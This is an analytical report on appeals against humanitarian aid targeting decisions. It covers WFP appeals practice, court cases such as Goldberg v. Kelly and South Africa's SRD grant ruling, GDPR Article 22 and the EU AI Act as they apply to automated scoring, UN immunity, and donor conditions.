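Few managers would want to keep half of their places empty for successful appeals while people are hungry. But if appeals succeeded at Mauritania's rate, filling those places on the first day would give many of them to households with a weaker claim than families who were left out. A more accurate first selection would reduce both the suffering and the number of places that need to be held back, so money for updating old records before the selection may be better value than money for correcting them afterwards.

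Two of the three options UNHCR and WFP give for when the buffer runs out are to ask donors for more and to reduce the size of the aid packages so that more families can have one. If the district agency had no buffer and divided 4,000 full rations among its original 4,000 households and 1,480 successful appellants, each would get 73 percent of a ration. WFP says its guidance sets a minimum ration of 70 percent of daily nutritional needs. The reduced ration would be just above that minimum if a full ration met those needs.

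The third option is to put families who win their appeals on a waiting list. This at least keeps a record of what the agency owes them, but Household A would still be hungry after winning, now because of a shortage rather than the original mistake. The list should therefore show how long each family has been waiting. Otherwise, an office could report a high success rate for appeals even if none of the families who won had received food.

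Removing households that don't need aid could also free up places. Some operations encourage refugees to point out self-reliant neighbours. UNHCR and WFP warn that this is probably too risky where relations in the community are weak, and anyone who loses aid this way should also be able to appeal.

### When the list cannot change

Most WFP offices have a way to receive complaints. WFP describes its community feedback mechanism as the main entry point in each country for feedback, questions and grievances. But the evaluators' full report, WFP (2026), found the ability to appeal inadequate across most of WFP's operations. One main reason was that the number of people on the list was fixed. Many offices had no buffer, so they often could not add a family mid-cycle even when its appeal was justified.

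In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, displaced families who arrived between selection rounds typically had to wait six months for the next one. Complaints about exclusion there fell from 21.8 percent of all feedback in 2023 to 7.7 percent in 2024. The evaluators treat this drop as a sign of better selection. It could also mean that people stopped complaining because the feedback system could not act on valid requests between rounds.

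In Haiti, WFP's partner organisations had to register at least 125 percent of the planned number of people, then remove the extra 25 percent during verification. If WFP planned to assist 4,000 households, the partners would register 5,000 and remove 1,000, even if all 5,000 qualified. WFP's country office had no formal way for those households to contest their exclusion.

An appeals procedure can stop working when the budget shrinks, as happened in Jordan. After WFP changed its selection method there in 2023, appeals put a number of families back on the list, but after another round of prioritization in 2024 there was no similar flexibility. WFP's South Sudan office keeps a contingency reserve and adjusts its numbers through monthly distribution plans, so lists can change even in a very difficult operation. The evaluators present this reserve as a planning tool and do not report that families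 can use it to win appeals.

Appeals also get lost because offices don't route them through the formal feedback system. People often turn to local leaders instead, but a displaced family or a member of a minority may have no access to these leaders or may fear retaliation. The problem is worse if the leader influenced the original list, as people in Nigeria reportedly suspected. In the countries the evaluators studied, people repeatedly complained that they did not know who had the authority to decide or how to appeal. Telling them who decides and where to appeal would address both complaints, but the person named could do little if there were no places left on the aid list.

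The evaluators recommended that WFP require its country offices to turn feedback mechanisms into working appeals processes, with some flexibility to adjust the lists. Managers agreed only in part, according to WFP's *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026). They argued that a feedback mechanism can receive and forward an appeal, but that changing a list is the targeting unit's job. That distinction is correct, and the targeting unit should be responsible for changes. But the managers planned only guidance, due by June 2026: a note on handling appeals, a template for procedures, and advice on planning numbers to leave room for people whose appeals succeed. An office that follows this guidance could build a good appeals process, but guidance is weaker than the requirement the evaluators recommended.

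Offices will also have less help, because WFP expected to phase out the joint hub that had supported all four appeals processes. In Mauritania, the hub itself analysed and reported on the appeals data. Once it closes, an office will need its own analyst to track how many appeals it receives and how many succeed.

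## Who can legally require reasons and an appeal?

The legal rights of a family refused aid depend heavily on who made the decision. If it was a government, the family can often go to court. If it was a charity based in the European Union, the family may be able to use data protection law. If it was a United Nations agency, national courts cannot hear the case unless the UN agrees, so the family has only the procedures the agency chooses to offer.

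| Who refused the family | Main source of rights | What the family can require | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | Constitution and welfare law | Often reasons and a review, though this varies by country | Courts |
| A charity under EU law | Data protection law | Its own data and, if a score effectively decided, an explanation and human review | Data protection authorities and courts |
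| A UN agency | The agency's own policies | Whatever those policies offer | The agency |

A government, a UN agency and its partner organisations may all be involved in one distribution. In Haiti, WFP started from a government registry and had partner organisations register people, so a family there might have to find out who made the decision before asking for reasons or appealing.

### Goldberg v. Kelly

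The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is the classic ruling on what a government owes people before it stops their aid. The case began with 20 New Yorkers who had lost their welfare payments or were about to lose them. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his for refusing counselling for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he sued, without settling who was right.

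By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, New York had introduced some safeguards. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before sending a letter with reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review and could send a written statement. A full hearing was available only after the payments stopped. It was supposed to take place within 10 working days of a request, with a decision within 12 more, but officials admitted they did not meet these deadlines.

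The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. Before ending someone's welfare, a state had to provide:

- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to speak to the decision-maker, present evidence and question opposing witnesses;
- permission to bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to pay for one;
- a decision that rested on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, with reasons;
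- an impartial decision-maker who had taken no part in the original decision.

The timing mattered most because someone who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing, and looking for food leaves less time and energy to fight the decision. The Court also thought written statements were unrealistic for people with little education. The caseworker couldn't speak for them either, having usually gathered the facts against them.

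Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the state would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, and that many of them would have too little property for the state to recover the money. He also predicted that officials would investigate new applicants exhaustively before accepting them, so people in need would wait longer.

Black's objection is stronger in humanitarian aid, where the number of places is often fixed. In the Lebanese experiment, WFP dropped about 33,300 households and roughly half of them appealed. If WFP had kept supplying all the appellants until it decided their cases, it would have needed nearly 17,000 extra parcels a month, two-thirds as many as it gave the 25,160 households it kept. UNHCR and WFP's advice to answer appeals before aid changes follows the same reasoning as *Goldberg*, but costs less if staff start early enough.

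The ruling would also cover few aid recipients, even if it applied outside the United States. It protected people already receiving benefits that a law entitled them to. Household A, refused at its first assessment, would have a weaker claim than a family that had received parcels for years, and in most aid programmes neither has a statutory entitlement. The Supreme Court narrowed the principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. Since then, American courts have weighed what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. The Idaho home care ruling on unexplained budget cuts comes from this line of cases.

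### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

A court can also strike down the method used to select recipients, as a South African court did in January 2025. The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, a state welfare payment for adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. The grant began during the pandemic and is now worth R370 (about $23) a month.

The Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes how the vetting worked. People could apply only online, where they declared their income and answered questions about how they supported themselves. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then checked their names against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asked banks how much money had entered the applicants' accounts that month. SASSA refused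 anyone who had received more than R624. If the databases and the bank disagreed, SASSA used the bank's answer.

In these checks, which the regulations called a "proxy means test", software matched records and compared deposits with a threshold. It did not predict anyone's poverty. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, draws lessons about AI from the case, but the judgment does not mention a model that learned from data.

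The bank check counted money regardless of its purpose. Suppose a woman earns R650 in a month and sends all of it to her brother, who is looking after her children. The check could count the same R650 in both their accounts and disqualify them both. The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, which brought the case, complained of this kind of double counting, and of loans and one-off gifts being treated as income.

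The databases were also out of date. In a 2021 report that the organisations cited, a South African research unit found that the unemployment data were one to two years old. It suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 percent. That estimate predates the version of the rules that the court examined.

An appeal could not correct either fault. A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but could not submit evidence that was not in the application. The woman in the example could not send the tribunal proof that she had passed the money on. The government conceded during the case that this process was too narrow.

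Judge Leonard Twala found both checks unconstitutional. He called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's databases, and noted that SASSA's reports had called the bank check a "blunt instrument". He accepted that a large grant needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that the government was using these checks to keep the number of recipients down and save money, in breach of the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, while the budget covered 10.5 million.

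Between March and April 2022, when new rules took effect, applications fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The automated checks cannot account for the whole drop, because the new rules also lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350 and ended other ways of applying. A settlement later raised the threshold to R624.

Twala ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and ruled that only regular income counted. He also allowed new evidence on appeal and struck down a rule that let SASSA stop paying approved applicants if the budget ran out. The government had asked for about two years to fix the problems, but he gave it four months to produce plans for ending payment delays and raising the grant.

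This kind of ruling could help Household B, whose record was correct but whose debt did not count. Twala could remove a rule that affected everybody, while Michigan's judges could overturn one fraud finding at a time. Organisations brought the case in the public interest, so millions of applicants did not each need a lawyer. But Twala did not specify what should replace the checks, and a system that relied only on applicants' declarations would probably accept more people who were not in need.

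### The state's appeal

None of this is final. Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because the case was complex, according to *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

The National Treasury defended the checks as a reasonable way to protect public money. It had argued in the High Court that no other method could measure individual income as reliably on this scale, and that a broader appeals process would correct wrongful refusals. On appeal, it said the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year and that Twala had intruded on the government's power to set budgets, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. The appeal judges asked whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

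Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reported that the organisations put the database error rate at 33 percent and the share of appeals rejected at 99 percent. The rejection rate does not prove whether the refusals were right, because a tribunal that can look only at the information that led to a refusal will tend to reach the same result. In Rwanda, where families could correct their records, 71 percent of appeals succeeded.

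The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled when officials later briefed Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is delaying a permanent replacement until the court rules. About eight million people receive the grant, and SASSA was still checking bank accounts monthly at the time of the hearing. Someone the checks wrongly excluded in January 2025 could therefore have won in court and still be without the money more than 19 months later.

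### When a score counts as the decision

Constitutional rules on welfare do not usually bind charities, but charities established in the EU must follow its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even when they process data about people elsewhere. For example, the GDPR applies when a French charity selects families in Chad as part of its French office's work.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing food or cash aid would very probably qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the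 decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 can apply whether or not a tool is AI. The GDPR defines "profiling" as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their economic situation or health. Software that adds up Household A's points fits that definition, as does a learned model. Stricter rules apply to health data, which would include a disability. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a doubtful basis when a family believes it will not receive food unless it agrees.

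The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve every result. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

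The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave OQ without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision because it had not made one, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. This was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court relied on the fact that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The duties under Article 22 therefore fell on the scoring company as well as the lender, according to the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman in *CJEU confirms preparatory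 acts can be automated individual decisions*. The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful, because the German court still had to determine whether a national exception allowed it.

SCHUFA was about credit, and it is uncertain how a court would apply it to food aid. But its reasoning fits a charity whose supplier scores households and whose staff refuse nearly everyone below the cut-off. Having a clerk click to approve each refusal would not be enough to avoid Article 22. The charity would have a stronger case that a person decided if its caseworkers examined files, phoned families and regularly departed from the score for good reasons.

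If a UN agency calculates the scores and a charity only hands out the food, the family can make a GDPR claim against the charity, but the charity may not know the formula. UN immunity prevents the family from taking the agency, which knows the formula, to court. The German court was worried about this gap, and the SCHUFA ruling does not close it when a UN agency produced the score.

### What the organisation has to explain

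When Article 22 applies, a person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

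For Household A, the explanation could be one sentence saying that a disability was missing from its data, and the family could then use a separate GDPR right to have the data corrected. That right would not help Household B, whose data were correct. Household B could contest the decision under Article 22, but a reviewer might just confirm that debt did not count.

The company had claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as an automatic reason to refuse one. A company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Idaho judges considered similar compromises.

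The rights in Article 22 of the GDPR are strongest when a machine effectively decides. A charity that gives caseworkers real authority over each refusal may therefore owe families less explanation under that article than one that follows an automated score. The families could still ask for copies of their data, but a charity that wants people to be able to appeal should give reasons in both cases.

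Enforcing these rights from a refugee camp would be difficult. A family can complain to a data protection authority for free, but it first has to know that the charity is European, that the law applies and where to write. The authority could order the charity to comply or fine it, but neither would necessarily put the family back on the distribution list.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, are meant to use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance (Annex III, point 5(a)). The same applies to systems meant for granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming that assistance.

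The limit to public authorities excludes much humanitarian aid. A charity that runs a cash programme for asylum seekers under contract to a ministry would probably be covered, but one that distributes its own donations probably would not. It is less clear whether a charity is covered when a European government funds its programme abroad, but a grant alone may not mean the charity is acting on the government's behalf.

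Many eligibility tools would also fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Household A's points score is such a system. The definition would cover a learned model, but it is more debatable whether it covers a simple regression, which many proxy means tests use. A family refused aid because of its points score may therefore have rights under the GDPR but none under the AI Act.

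Where the Act does apply, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before first using the system, public bodies must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights.

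Under the EU AI Act, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it can apply even when a person made the final decision. But the Act does not give a family refused aid the right to have the decision reversed. The family can complain to a market surveillance authority, but that authority's job is to supervise the AI system, not to reconsider individual cases.

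The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Until then, families must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### Why national courts cannot hear cases against UN agencies

Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN, including UNHCR and WFP, is immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case. Household A could not ask a local judge to order either agency to correct the household's record, and a European data protection authority could not enforce the GDPR against them.

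The same convention requires the UN to provide some other way to settle disputes "of a private law character", such as a claim over a traffic accident. A family might argue that this includes a wrongful refusal of aid, but the UN would probably disagree. In 2013 it rejected claims by Haitian victims of a cholera epidemic that scientists had linked to UN peacekeepers, saying that considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. Deciding who gets limited food looks even more like a policy matter than those claims did.

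Courts have upheld the UN's immunity even when people had no other way to pursue their claims. In 2016 an American appeals court dismissed a case brought by cholera victims, although the UN had not offered them a way to settle their claims. The European Court of Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion in 2013 in a case brought by relatives of people killed in the Srebrenica massacre. A family that sued the UN over a refusal of aid would be asking for an exception to immunity that was denied in both cases.

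### What the agencies' own rules can change

UN organisations have their own data protection rules. Principles from 2018 apply across the UN system and require organisations to keep personal data accurate and tell people how to request access, correction or deletion. UNHCR's 2022 general policy on data protection sets out these rights for refugees in more detail and lets them object to how the agency uses their data. UNHCR itself decides how to respond to these requests and objections, with no outside regulator.

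Several internal routes are open to a refused family, but most of them lead to something other than a new eligibility decision.

| Route | What it can change | Can it reverse a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection request | The family's record | Only if staff then reassess the household |
| Complaint to the inspector general | The consequences for staff or partners who committed misconduct | No |
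| Community feedback mechanism | Where a complaint goes | Only if targeting staff act on it |
| Appeals process, where one exists | The household's category | Yes, if both agencies agree and there is a place |

The inspector general's office could investigate a clerk who demanded a bribe to record a disability, but not one who forgot to ask about it, because that would not be misconduct. Even after a bribery case, someone outside that office would have to put the family on the list.

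UN staff have stronger rights against their employer than aid recipients have against the agencies that assist them. A UNHCR employee who loses her job can take the agency to the UN Dispute Tribunal, which has independent judges, but a refugee who loses her cash assistance has no equivalent. UNHCR also gives more protection to people who apply for refugee status through its own procedures. Refused applicants are supposed to receive written reasons and can appeal to an officer who was not involved in the first decision. UNHCR staff therefore already know how to run an internal appeal with reasons and a second decision-maker, although they spend far more time on a refugee-status case than on a household on a targeting list.

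### Should the agencies keep their immunity?

The best argument for immunity is that some governments would use their courts against the people an agency is trying to help. If families from a persecuted minority had fled to a camp, for example, a judge loyal to the government could order UNHCR to hand over its registration records as evidence in an appeal. Another judge might order WFP to move food from an opposition district to one that supports the president. An agency that ignored such an order could have its bank accounts frozen or its staff arrested. Immunity gives it a legal basis for refusing.

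It also spares the agency from having to follow dozens of legal systems at once. Otherwise, WFP could face different rules on notice, evidence and hearings in every country, and spend money on lawyers instead of food.

These are good reasons to keep national judges from deciding who receives aid, but they do not justify leaving the agency as the only judge of its own decisions, because the UN could appoint independent reviewers who answer to no government. It has done this for people on the Security Council's sanctions list for Islamic State and al-Qaida, who since 2009 have been able to ask an independent ombudsperson to review their cases. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or refers the matter to the Security Council.

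That list has only a few hundred names, while Uganda had 27,039 aid appeals in four months. An independent reviewer could not hear every appeal, but could hear those that had already failed inside the agency. In Mauritania, about 1,370 appeals failed. If one in ten of those families had asked for an outside review, the reviewer would have had about 137 cases. At the four or five cases a day that UNHCR and WFP expected of a caseworker in Uganda, one reviewer would have needed about 30 working days.

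The reviewer would need the power to change a result, or at least to make the agency reply publicly, and the agency would still need places for the families who won their appeals. Security is the harder problem because an outsider who can read refugee files is another person a hostile government could pressure. Reviewers could work from another country and see only the files under appeal. Some risk would remain, but much less than if a local court were given the records.

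### Voluntary standards and donor conditions

The Core Humanitarian Standard is the aid sector's best-known promise to the people it assists. Two of the nine commitments in its 2024 edition are that people can take part in decisions that affect them, and that they can safely report concerns and complaints and get them addressed. Many charities have adopted the standard, and some have independent auditors certify that they meet it.

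An auditor checks the organisation's system as a whole and does not decide whether a particular household should have qualified. The commitment covers every kind of complaint, from rude staff to sexual exploitation, and has no detailed rules for eligibility appeals. A charity could reply promptly and politely to a refused family even if nobody had the authority to reconsider the refusal. Because the standard is voluntary, the family cannot sue the charity for failing to meet it.

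Donors could turn these promises into obligations, because they can attach conditions to money for charities and UN agencies alike. They already do this for fraud and sexual exploitation. A condition on eligibility decisions could require the organisation to:

- give written or spoken reasons for every adverse decision, along with instructions for appealing;
- have someone who did not make the decision review each appeal within a fixed time;
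- keep places in reserve for families who win;
- publish how many families appealed, how many won and how many of those actually received aid;
- let an independent reviewer re-examine a sample of refusals and failed appeals.

The SAFE AI framework also asks donors to write its requirements into their funding, but a condition like this one should cover points scores and committees as well as AI. Donors should agree on a single version, since an agency with ten donors could otherwise have to produce ten different reports on the same appeals. They would also have to pay for what they require, because an agency told to hold 770 places in reserve without money for them would have to turn away 770 more households on the first day.

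The main weakness is that only the donor can enforce the condition. If the agency ignores it, the donor can demand changes or withhold money, but the family can only hope that the donor finds out. Withholding money could also hurt the people the condition was meant to protect, because the agency might respond by cutting people from the distribution list. It would be safer for the donor to set aside part of the grant for appeals from the start and pay it out as the organisation hires reviewers and decides cases. In a contract with a charity, the donor could also give refused families a right to enforce the condition themselves, where the law governing the contract allows it.
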